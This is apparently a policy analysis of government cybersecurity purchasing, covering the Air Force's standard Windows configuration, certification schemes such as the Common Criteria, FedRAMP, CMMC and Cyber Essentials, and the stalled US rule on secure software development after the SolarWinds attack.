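The timing suggests that the contract did little to shorten patch times until the Air Force changed its own operations. Peterson became chief information officer in November 2005, and the standard configuration reached most computers only in 2006 or later. When he said that patching had taken 57 days a year and a half earlier, he was probably describing a time when the Microsoft deal was already in force.

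Paller thought it essential that PCs arrive with the settings installed, because changing 500,000 computers one by one would have been astronomically expensive. But the Air Force's bulk purchasing programme bought only about 129,000 computers between October 2005 and May 2007, so unless bases bought many more themselves, most of the 425,000 converted machines must have received the settings after delivery. Windows lets administrators send settings to a whole network from a central server, and the Air Force planned to reapply its settings at every login and every 90 minutes.

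The State Department already scored each of its offices on security, using scans every few days. In early 2010, after attackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser against Google, the department gave that flaw more weight in the scores. Within six days, its offices had patched 90 percent of the vulnerable computers, Paller told the Senate. At the Defense Department, an official told him, the figure was still below 70 percent after five months. Both departments had reported to GAO that nearly all their Windows XP computers had a standard configuration, so standard settings alone did not produce fast patching. State could see which machines lacked the patch, and managers could see which offices were behind. The comparison is rough, because Defense has far more computers, and Paller did not give a separate figure for the Air Force.

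The Air Force also had gaps in its own central control. In 2004 Gilligan had promised "comply or do not connect" within 18 months. According to Paller, the unit responsible for the network found in 2010 that more than 30 percent of the Air Force's antivirus packages were out of date, and it had to build its own tool to find the affected computers and isolate them until they were updated.

The clearest benefit of the contract was that Microsoft tested patches on the Air Force's configuration, which the Air Force would otherwise have had to do itself. Merging 38 contracts also gave Gilligan a reason to impose one configuration on commands that had always made their own choices. Any organisation willing to manage its computers centrally could have gained many of the other benefits, whatever its contract with Microsoft.

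### Identical machines fail together

One objection to the deal was that identical computers have the same weaknesses. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans*, a blog post by a former Air Force network defender, accepted that standard machines are easier to patch. It asked whether this outweighed the risk that a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, could take over all of them. It recommended keeping a backup on a different operating system, such as a Unix copy of a website that normally runs on Windows.

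The old variety gave the Air Force little protection of this kind, because most of its thousands of configurations were of Windows, and a flaw in Windows code usually exists whatever the settings are. A second operating system would have provided real diversity, but Gilligan had decided that switching to open-source software would cost too much.

The old variety also slowed patching. If technicians patch a fleet at a steady pace over 57 days and a worm appears on the tenth day, more than four-fifths of the computers are still vulnerable, while a fleet patched in three days is already safe. CISA now also gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The objection is stronger when attackers strike before a patch exists, because fast patching does not help against such attacks.

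Under central control, a bad update or setting can reach every computer at once. One agency in GAO's audit applied the federal settings without testing them and ran into problems. Officials at four agencies recommended introducing the settings in stages, and the Air Force had some bases try new versions first.

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm attacked Windows computers around the world. Weggeman (2018) told a Senate committee that Air Force crews found and secured their vulnerable machines within hours, and that none was infected. They used Tanium, a commercial tool that the Air Force had recently installed across its network. Tanium did in seconds or minutes what had taken days or weeks with earlier tools, so the 72-hour patching time of a decade before had probably not held for every patch.

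## Have security certification schemes made government suppliers more secure?

The Air Force bargained with one vendor over one product, and few agencies could do that for everything they buy. Under a certification scheme, a supplier goes through one examination against a published standard, and every agency can rely on the result. Governments have certified products, cloud services and suppliers' own computer networks, but a buyer can learn little about one of these from a certificate for another. The company behind the parks agency's booking program might secure its own network well, with locked-down laptops and a second factor at every login, and still sell a program with the flaw in the surname box.

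| Scheme | What it certifies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (US, 1983) | Products, mainly operating systems | A centre at the National Security Agency |
| FIPS 140 (US and Canada, 1994) | Encryption components | Laboratories that the vendor pays, then the two governments |
| Common Criteria (international, 1996) | Products | Laboratories that the vendor pays, then a government body |
| FedRAMP (US, 2011) | Cloud services | Accredited assessors, then the government |
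| Cyber Essentials (UK, 2014) | The supplier's own network | A private certification body |
| CMMC (US defence, 2020) | The supplier's own network | The supplier, an accredited assessor or the defence department |

### "C2 by '92"

The US government once sought secure computers mainly by paying for research and custom-built systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces its shift to evaluating products that companies developed. The evaluation standard was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover. The National Computer Security Center published it in 1983, and it became a defence department standard in 1985 (Chokhani, 1992).

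The book defined seven classes. A product in class C2 had to give each user a separate login, let owners control who could read their files, and keep a record of what users did. The top class, A1, also required a mathematical argument that the design enforced its security rules. Even A1 had limits. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) describes how impractical it was to eliminate covert channels, which are indirect routes by which one program can leak a secret to another, for instance by slowing the machine down in a pattern.

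In 1987 a national policy gave agencies five years to reach C2 on shared systems that held sensitive information, a goal officials called "C2 by '92". The centre evaluated products for free, but an evaluation could take years, and vendors kept releasing new versions in the meantime. Agencies also kept buying unrated products, so a vendor that waited for a rating gained few sales. In the earlier model's terms, certification raised C and added almost nothing to G. Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled an A1 system in 1990, after years of development managed by Lipner, because it expected too few customers.

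Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, three years after the deadline, when Microsoft was already selling version 3.51. The rating covered only computers with no network connection, which reflected the design of the Orange Book, the criteria behind it. Schaefer's retrospective on promoting the book, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, says its classes were explicitly directed at standalone computers. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, adds that its preset packages of requirements were well thought out but fitted other kinds of product badly.

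The book did influence products that everyone buys. Separate logins, file permissions and audit records became standard in commercial operating systems, although vendors' other customers wanted them too. These features limit what users can do when the software works as designed, but they don't remove programming errors that let attackers get around them.

### Common Criteria and the worm

In 1996 North American and European governments merged their separate standards into the Common Criteria. Under this scheme, a vendor describes its product's security and pays a licensed laboratory to check the description. A government body then issues a certificate that other member countries accept. O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* observes that standards matter quickly when the government that writes them is also one of the largest customers. Since 2002 US policy has required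 evaluated products in national security systems.

Windows 2000 earned a certificate at the fourth of seven assurance levels in October 2002. The following August, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the certified version. A competent evaluation could have missed this flaw, because at that level the laboratory studied design documents, tested the security features and read a sample of the source code. The flaw was in a network service, where a programmer had failed to check the length of a message.

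GAO examined the American part of the scheme in 2006 and found that evaluated products did not always meet agencies' needs and that, without performance measures, nobody could tell whether the process was improving security. The United States has since moved from general assurance levels to standard test lists for each type of product, such as firewalls. These lists make evaluations shorter and easier to compare, but a product can pass the listed tests and still have serious flaws.

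### FIPS 140 and the uncertified patch

Encryption is easier to test in a laboratory than most software, because a tester can compare the output for a known input with the correct answer. FIPS 140 is the US standard for encryption modules, the components inside larger products that scramble and unscramble data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use certified modules. In the certification programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules. Vendors had to fix the flaws to get a certificate, so testing removed them before the sale.

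Laboratories can still miss a flaw when a product's output looks correct. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the German company Infineon generated encryption keys that appeared valid but that an attacker could work out. Products with the flawed code held both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

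A FIPS certificate covers one exact version of a module. Suppose a parks agency's booking program contains certified version 2.0 of a module, and the module's maker releases version 2.1 to fix a serious flaw. Until a laboratory has checked 2.1 and the government has processed the result, the agency can run either certified software with a known flaw or repaired software without a certificate. When the queue was long, reviews took more than a year.

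NIST has a shorter review process for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, and in January 2025 FedRAMP adopted a policy that lets cloud services use patched versions of certified modules. Both reduce the conflict between patching and staying certified, but a vendor that wants to improve a module for a less urgent reason must still weigh the improvement against the cost and delay of another review.

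### FedRAMP

Before 2011, each federal agency examined each cloud service itself. Under FedRAMP, the provider hires an accredited assessor to test the service against security measures drawn from NIST. The middle of the three levels has more than 300 of these measures. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the evidence. Agencies must use the programme for cloud services that hold federal data, so the certificate has a commercial value that the Orange Book ratings lacked.

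Getting FedRAMP authorization for a cloud service was slow and expensive. In January 2024 GAO reported that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and that agencies and providers did not track costs consistently. A provider also generally needed an agency to sponsor it, so a small company without a federal customer could struggle to get the authorization it needed to win federal customers.

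In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that replaces much of the written description with automated checks of the running service and drops the need for a sponsor. GSA said that FedRAMP authorised 114 services in fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and that the wait had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. Most of those services came through the older process, where FedRAMP cleared a backlog. The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's own review, which comes after the provider has spent months or more preparing.

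Faster approval doesn't show whether certified services suffer fewer break-ins, and no published comparison seems to exist. Microsoft's cloud email had a FedRAMP authorisation when intruders broke into it in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated, recommended that FedRAMP re-examine some services after serious incidents and revisit older authorisations. An earlier assessment would have had little chance of detecting the intruders' forged login tokens.

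### From promises to inspections in the defence industry

CMMC covers the computers a contractor uses for its own work. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for Patriot and other missile systems, disclosed that an attacker had used a phishing email to get into an employee's mailbox. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance software vendor, the attacker could have read engineering documents, though IEH found no evidence that anyone had taken them. The defence department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold similar documents.

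Federal contract information is anything not meant for the public that a company receives or produces under a federal contract. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive material that must be protected under a law or policy, such as technical drawings of a weapon. Since 2016, companies with federal contract information have had to meet 15 basic security requirements. For controlled unclassified information, the Defense Department requires companies to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which include second-factor logins, access limits, patching and log reviews.

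For years, defense contractors attested to their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that they did not consistently meet those requirements, and the next year the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program's three levels, which resulted from a simplification announced in 2021.

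| Level | Requirements | Who was to check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The company |
| 2: controlled information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related material, an accredited assessor, every three years | The company |
| 3: controlled information for critical programmes | 110 and 24 more | Defence department assessors, every three years | Suspended |

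Phase 1 of CMMC, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have made outside assessment a routine condition of Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *About CMMC* now describes the programme as paused in Phase 1. According to Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), contracting officers must also remove outside assessments from current solicitations and contracts. The 110 requirements and the duty to report break-ins still apply.

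In late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Two thousand certificates

Companies could volunteer for outside assessment from early 2025. The number holding a Level 2 certificate reached 1,074 by March 2026, according to Secureframe, and about 2,000 by August, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors. The August total is about 1 percent of the defence department's suppliers, although many of the rest never handle controlled information.

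The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) warned that Phase 2 would have pushed more than 120,000 small firms towards "only about 100 approved assessors". Those 100 are assessment companies, and the Cyber AB counts over 1,100 individual assessors working for them, but there was still a shortage. Companies earned roughly 200 certificates a month between March and August, and at that rate 120,000 would take almost fifty years. The wait would have been much shorter than that because the pace was rising, some of those firms would have qualified for self-assessment, and requirements were to enter new contracts gradually. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

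GAO had raised the problem in March. Officials told it that they had not planned for a shortage of assessors because they could not control the number, and that they could issue waivers if necessary. GAO answered that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of verifying compliance. The department also had to teach its buyers to choose the right certification level for each contract. Programme officials wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the start, but 267 had done so by September 2025.

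The US Department of Defense's inspector general found weaknesses in how assessment companies were authorised, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*. The inspector general made ten recommendations, including a quality check to ensure that each company met all 12 conditions before it began work.

### What a small firm pays

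Estimates of the cost differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars because they count different things.

| Estimate for a small firm at Level 2 | Self-assessment | Outside assessment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence department | $34,277 | $101,752 | The assessment |
| SBA | Up to $388,600 | Up to $593,800 | All compliance costs |

The defence department's figures, which the contractor SSE (2026) quotes, leave out the cost of fixing whatever falls short, and the department had required those fixes since 2016. SBA counts the total cost to the firm. Both approaches are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions about the suspension. By SBA's estimates, a firm that moves from outside assessment to self-assessment saves at most about $205,000 and still faces costs of up to $388,600. Roughly two-thirds of the burden that SBA objected to comes from meeting the security requirements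 and documenting them, and those obligations remain in force.

The Cyber AB had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and its response to the department describes in unusual detail how it spent the money. It had few technical staff, so it hired an outside company to run much of its security. It also paid for Microsoft's more expensive government cloud and for a practice assessment before the real one. Staff spent long hours writing policies in wording that advisers had recommended for passing the assessment. The Cyber AB considered second-factor logins the most valuable measure, followed by access limits, logging and patching, and considered much of the paperwork the least valuable.

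Uncertainty about what needs protecting also adds costs. If an agency labels documents inconsistently, a main contractor may demand Level 2 from every subcontractor to be safe, including some that will never see controlled information. According to Secureframe, the SBA's Office of Advocacy said small firms raised this concern most often. Clearer labels would cut costs without lowering the standard for any firm that holds sensitive material.

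A Senate bill also proposed direct grants of up to $100,000 for small firms and newcomers, with a total budget of $50 million. That would fund 500 firms at the maximum award.

### Can suppliers mark their own work?

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 organisations and individuals answered the defence department's request for comments on CMMC, and that more than half supported the pause. Respondents chose to take part and many would have had to pay for the assessments, so this is weak evidence about whether assessments work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made a more substantive criticism. She said that an assessment captures security at one moment, although security changes constantly, and that CMMC ignored manufacturers' production-line machinery. An attack on that machinery can stop a factory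 and hurt the military even if no documents are exposed.

Her first point also applies to self-assessment, which now happens every three years at Level 2, with a yearly confirmation. Self-assessment also has a poor record. The 2019 audit is one piece of evidence, and another is the case of LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor that the defence department's own assessors scored at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to meet the security terms of two Navy contracts for almost four years. One case does not show how common the problem is, but the Cyber AB's experience suggests why it might be common. Its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside ones, and it points out that technical staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessments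 to exist, which is a reason to discount its advocacy, but less of a reason to discount its admission about itself.

The government now relies on the threat of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from contractors who knowingly misstate their compliance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these cases have continued since the suspension. LOGZONE's settlement was smaller than SBA's upper estimate of a small firm's compliance costs, so a contractor that thinks it is unlikely to be caught might still save money by not fully complying. Legal fees and the risk of losing future contracts add to the cost of being caught.

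Large contractors have kept up some of the pressure that the department dropped. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that handle controlled information for proof of certification by 30 July. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers with Level 2 status, including self-assessed status, skip its risk questionnaire. After the pause, Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to carry on. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, already had Level 2 or were still working towards it. Redspin's customers are likely to be keener on certification than the average contractor.

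Civilian agencies may soon impose similar duties without outside assessors. A proposed FAR rule, reissued in June 2026, would require nearly all federal contractors to protect controlled information under a newer edition of the NIST requirements and to attest to their own compliance. Any cloud service they use to store the information would have to match FedRAMP's middle level, a test that defence contractors already find confusing. The Cyber AB complains that a small firm must first work out whether its IT provider counts as a cloud service. Waldron (2026), who heads a trade association of government suppliers, has asked the defence department to align CMMC with FedRAMP's new rules.

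Neither the defence department nor GAO appears to have published a comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors. Certificates date only from 2025, so there would be little data to compare yet. Such a comparison would also face a problem that is easy to see in Britain's older and cheaper scheme.

### Britain's cheaper certificate

Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, requires five protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access controls and malware protection. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire, which a certification body marks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's machines. The basic certificate lasts a year and costs roughly £320 to £600 plus tax, depending on the company's size. That is under 1 percent of what the US defence department expects a small firm to spend on an outside Level 2 assessment.

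Since October 2014, British central government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for contracts that involve personal data or certain IT services. Tens of thousands of organisations now certify each year, in a country with more than five million businesses. Some certify for contracts, and others because a customer asks or because they want the cyber insurance included for smaller British organisations.

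The government's October 2024 impact evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews. About four in five users were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. Users can judge whether the scheme made them take security more seriously, but they cannot see the attacks that would have succeeded without it. Organisations that pay to renew a certificate also probably think better of the scheme than those that let theirs lapse.

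The government's most quoted figure is that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would have had fewer claims anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 careful firms each have a 1 percent chance of a claim a year and 9,000 careless firms each have a 10 percent chance. Half of the careful firms and none of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect. The certified firms would make 5 claims, a rate of 1 percent, and the other 9,500 would make 905, a rate of about 9.5 percent. The certified firms' claim rate would be almost 90 percent lower, although the certificate had prevented no claims.

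Real firms are unlikely to divide so neatly, so the controls probably account for part of the 92 percent. A better comparison would track claims before and after certification at firms that certified only because a contract required it, alongside claims at similar firms without such a contract.

The evidence for the controls themselves is more direct. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University tested them on networks modelled on those of small businesses, using 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls wholly or partly blocked nearly all the attacks. This supports the choice of the five controls, but the researchers knew the controls were in place, whereas a certification body marking a questionnaire has to trust the answers.

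### A well-run company with a flawed product

Cyber Essentials and CMMC protect information that a supplier holds and were not designed to test the products it sells. GAO notes that the defence security clauses exempt contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. A machine shop that receives drawings of a missile part therefore has to meet 110 requirements, while a company that sells the defence department a standard office program may have to meet none. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep the drawings secret, but it means that CMMC puts almost no pressure on the makers of software used across the department.

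The distinction between the security of a supplier's own systems and the security of its product partly disappears with cloud services, because the supplier runs the product on its own machines. A FedRAMP assessor who checks how the provider patches its servers is also checking part of the security of the product the customer uses.

The security of a supplier's network also matters for ordinary software, because an attacker inside it can alter a program while the company is building it. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into the network of SolarWinds and inserted malicious code into updates for its Orion network management program. About 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, installed them. CMMC applies to systems that handle sensitive government information, so it would have covered the machines that built those updates only if they also held such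 information. A product certificate would have offered little more protection, because the laboratory examines the version that the vendor submits and the attackers altered later versions.

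## Why did the US rule on secure software development stall?

In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered a purchasing rule on how vendors build software. As of December 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) still has no such rule. As a weaker substitute, the government required vendors to sign a form for about a year and a half, before the Trump administration made it optional.

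### An attack on the build

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A build server turns that code into the program that customers install. The company then adds a digital signature, which lets a customer's computer check who made the program and whether anyone has changed it since.

The Russian intruders got into SolarWinds' network in 2019 and later hid a small program on the build server. Each time the server began to build Orion, the program swapped one source file for a copy containing a back door, then restored the original when the build ended, so SolarWinds' programmers saw only their own code. Starting in March 2020, the company signed and distributed the altered updates.

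The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. According to the White House, they went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, often by stealing keys to their cloud services. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

Careful SolarWinds customers were no safer than others. Those that patched quickly got the back door sooner, the update's signature was genuine, and an audit of the stored source code would have found nothing. Customers' safety depended on how well SolarWinds guarded its build server, which they rarely asked about.

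### Biden's order and NIST's framework

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. *F5, SolarWinds, and the Lethargy of the FAR Council* (Leiserson, 2025) describes what happened to it. Leiserson was one of the first employees of the White House's cyber office and supports the policy. Biden gave the FAR Council between 120 and 150 days to propose rules on standard security terms, reporting break-ins and sharing information about threats. A rule on software development was to come later, because the standards institute NIST first had to describe what secure development involves.

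NIST worked quickly. The Department of Commerce's *Progress in Implementing Section 4 of Executive Order 14028* (2022) reported to Biden that the department's own institute had met every deadline. Three weeks after the order, NIST held a workshop with more than 1,400 participants. It also defined "critical software", broadly programs that have deep access to a system or perform security functions. On 4 February 2022 it published version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which sorts its practices into four groups.

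| Practice group | What NIST recommends | What the booking company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | Assign responsibility, train staff, secure the machines used for development | Keep the build server apart from the office network |
| Protect the software | Control who can change the code, let customers verify releases | Require a second factor from anyone who can edit the code |
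| Produce well-secured software | Consider likely attacks during design, review and test the code, ship safe settings | Run a scanning tool that flags the surname box |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | Accept reports, fix flaws, find their root causes | Check the other boxes for the same mistake |

The framework leaves the methods to each company, so vendors with very different practices could both say that they use scanning tools. One might scan its code every night and refuse to release a program with an unresolved serious warning, while another runs the same tool once and ignores most of the results.

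### What the vendors signed

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to use software only if its producer had attested to following NIST's guidance. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, the policy covered operating systems, applications, cloud services, firmware and products containing software. Agencies were supposed to start collecting these attestations within a year, but CISA did not finish the standard form until March 2024. Vendors of critical software had to sign it from June 2024, and other vendors from September.

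The requirement applied to software that a company had developed or substantially updated since M-22-18, and to cloud services that change continuously. Open-source programs that an agency downloaded for itself were exempt. The maker of the finished product signed, even when the agency bought it from a reseller, so the form reached the company that could actually fix the code. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign that the company:

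- builds its software in a secure environment, with separated systems, second-factor logins and logs of who has access
- makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of outside code trustworthy
- keeps records, as far as feasible, of where its own code and outside components came from
- scans for vulnerabilities before each release and accepts reports of them from outsiders

A company could submit an accredited assessor's report instead of signing.

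The first of these promises responds to the SolarWinds attack, and the last could catch ordinary mistakes such as the surname box. But Dempsey and colleagues pointed out that CISA had left important SSDF practices off the form, because it included only those Biden had named in 2021. The missing practices included studying likely attacks during design and tracing flaws to their root causes. The booking company could therefore fix the surname box, never check the phone number box for the same flaw, and still sign truthfully if its tools missed it. Dempsey and colleagues also criticised caveats such as "good-faith effort", which NIST had not put in the framework.

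A vendor that could not sign had to list the practices it lacked, describe how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension. Dempsey and colleagues noted that nothing required the plan to include a compliance date. They cited a survey of security professionals in which only 20 percent of companies were ready for the deadline and 16 percent used software bills of materials (SBOMs).

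### Three rules and their moving dates

An OMB memorandum binds only agencies, so the FAR Council had to issue a rule to make the promises part of every contract. The Council has had three relevant cases on its docket and has repeatedly postponed all of them.

| FAR case | Subject | Proposed | Target dates for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-017 | Reporting break-ins, sharing threat information, SBOMs | October 2023 | December 2024, February 2026, September 2026 |
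| 2021-019 | Standard security terms for contractors that run government systems | October 2023 | December 2024, November 2025 |
| 2023-002 | Secure development and attestation | Not proposed | November 2023, June 2026 |

In September 2021 the Council expected to publish the first two proposals in February 2022. It moved the date to August and then to December, and published them 29 months after Biden's order. *FAR Council lines up December release of first two rulemakings* (Friedman, 2024) reported that in July 2024 the Council still aimed to finish both that December. The rule on secure development started even later, and the *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (Federal Register, 2025) listed June 2026 as the date for its first draft.

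Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026) summarises the reporting rule proposed in 2023. Contractors would have to report an incident within eight hours, update the government every 72 hours, keep the affected data, supply SBOMs and pass these duties on to subcontractors. The rule would reach many ordinary software makers because, unlike the defence department's security clauses, it would cover some off-the-shelf products.

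Contract rules to implement an act of Congress have also been delayed. Weeks before the SolarWinds news, Congress passed the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which covers connected devices such as cameras and sensors. The act required NIST to write security guidelines for these devices. Since December 2022, agencies have needed a waiver to buy devices that would prevent them from following the guidelines. The Council put the matching contract rules into case 2021-019, which is still pending, like the others.

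Part of the delay comes from how the Council works. The defence department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA issue the FAR together, and OMB reviews their drafts. Leiserson found that defence and civilian staff had been "resolving differences" over the standard terms since December 2024 and working on OMB's objections to the secure development rule since May 2024. A staff report on the reporting rule was due in April 2024 and was still outstanding in December 2025. Rules on other subjects can take as long. The Council opened a case on controlled unclassified information in 2017 and did not publish its proposal until January 2025.

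The Council can work much faster, however. It drafted the model text for the 2025 overhaul within months and cut about 171,000 words, but only by postponing public comment, a step that would be hard to skip for a binding new duty on vendors. The difference in speed also suggests that neither White House gave the security rules as strong a push as the overhaul got. Under Biden, OMB's form may have reduced the pressure for a rule, since agencies already had something to collect.

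President Trump's order to overhaul the FAR limited it to provisions that a statute requires or that serve a few stated purposes, including national security. This makes a rule based only on an executive order harder to justify. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, a statement of its priorities for autumn 2025, still listed all three cases under national security. It based the secure development rule partly on M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, but OMB cancelled both a few months later. June 2026 seems to have passed without a proposal.

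The Council proposed a new Part 40 of the FAR that month. According to Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, it would merge several pending cybersecurity rules into one framework. Its best-developed part covers controlled unclassified information. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a breach of such information, up from eight hours in the earlier draft, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). The Aerospace Industries Association wanted 30 days. Procurement lawyers expected a final rule between the end of 2026 and the end of Trump's term. Morgan Lewis reported a target of September 2026 for the separate reporting rule, but no final version seems to have appeared. The proposal closest to completion would protect the government's information on contractors' computers but do little about flaws in the software they sell.

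### From promises to evidence and back

Without a FAR rule, agencies had to collect the forms outside their normal purchasing process. According to Leiserson, several inspectors general, agencies' internal watchdogs, found problems with how their agencies collected and reviewed the forms. This did not surprise him, because the FAR exists largely to make hundreds of agencies and their branches buy things in the same way. A contracting officer working through the FAR's list of clauses would not have found one requiring the forms.

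Biden's officials came to doubt the form. Executive Order 14144, which Biden signed on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, called for vendors to send CISA "artifacts" along with their signed forms. Artifacts are evidence of how a company works, such as summaries of its test results. CISA was to check a sample of the forms, and the White House's cyber director was to publish the results and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The order gave the FAR Council 150 days to implement the change, although the council had not yet proposed a rule for the form alone.

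In June 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14306 deleted these contracting provisions. It directed NIST to update the SSDF but did not change Executive Order 14028, so vendors still had to sign the original form. OMB ended that requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, which cancelled M-22-18. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware.

### Unproven or untried?

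In M-26-05, OMB described the earlier policy as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. "Unproven" is accurate, because nobody appears to have measured whether the form changed vendors' practices or whether products from vendors that signed it had fewer flaws. The survey's 20 percent figure describes how prepared companies were before the deadline, and no one seems to have repeated the survey afterwards.

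The evidence for "burdensome" is weaker, because OMB gave no cost figures. The law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) mentions only that the attestation had created some uncertainty. But OMB's argument doesn't depend on a high cost. If a careless vendor signs as readily as a careful one, the form doesn't help an agency tell them apart, and even a modest cost is wasted. The defence department's experience with self-assessment makes this a serious worry. Dempsey and colleagues wrote that every inspector general inquiry there had found contractors who made untrue statements. OMB also objected that the policy didn't address insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks.

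Defenders of the policy reply that the government never properly tried it. The requirement covered all kinds of software for only 16 months, no standard contract clause backed it, and agencies did not reliably collect the forms. Dempsey and colleagues had called the programme an experiment and expected OMB to improve it after the first round. They wanted the form to cover the whole SSDF, vendors to state publicly which tools they use, and vendors that broke their promises to be barred from federal sales. Leiserson argues that the FAR rule need not rely on self-attestation if the Trump administration knows a better way to encourage investment.

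Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells software-testing tools, concedes in SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts* that vendors can game attestations. He still considers them the cheapest step beyond trusting the vendor. His company gains when buyers demand more testing, but his point about cost is hard to dispute, because signing an attestation costs much less than the outside assessments that defence contractors face under CMMC.

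The defenders are right that uncollected forms are little evidence of whether the practices work. Their suggestion that a FAR rule would have stopped particular attacks is weaker. Leiserson's main example is F5, whose equipment distributes traffic among servers. In October 2025 F5 disclosed that intruders had long had access to the systems where it develops its BIG-IP product, and CISA gave agencies a week to patch. OMB's attestation policy was already in force when F5 discovered the intruders that August, but Leiserson doesn't report whether F5 had signed an attestation for BIG-IP. If it hadn't, the breach would point to poor enforcement, and if it had, to the limits of any written promise against a patient attacker.

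OMB's rules made it hard to tell whether the policy improved security. Vendors' plans for closing gaps were confidential, and nothing required agencies to publish the attestations. With public records, researchers could have counted the flaws attackers exploited in the products of vendors that had to change their practices in order to sign, before and after the change, and compared the trend with that of vendors that already met the requirements. The two groups differ in other ways, so the test would have been imperfect, but it would have given both administrations a better basis for deciding whether to keep the policy.

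M-26-05 may not reduce paperwork either. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that contractors must now follow each agency's requirements instead of one federal framework. A vendor that sells to 20 agencies will do more work than before if each agency writes its own questionnaire. If most agencies require nothing, the vendor will do less work, but the government will lose the advantage of pooled demand.

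### What agencies can still request

OMB suggests that agencies may add a contract term requiring vendors to provide an up-to-date SBOM on request. SBOMs are useful mainly when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to keep logs, and many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. With an SBOM for its booking program, the parks agency could search for the component's name and version in minutes. The SBOM would not show whether an attacker could reach the flawed component, and it would not reveal the flaw in the surname box, which is in the vendor's own code. For cloud services, OMB advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the live system, since one made from a test copy could differ.

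CISA has kept working on the SBOM format. In July 2026 it replaced the 2021 minimum contents with a version that adds ten data fields, including the author's signature and the tool that produced the SBOM. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* that the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies helped write the new version, and that it also applies to AI systems and cloud software. Foreign backing could matter more than the American rules, because a vendor that must produce an SBOM for several governments gains less by refusing one of them.

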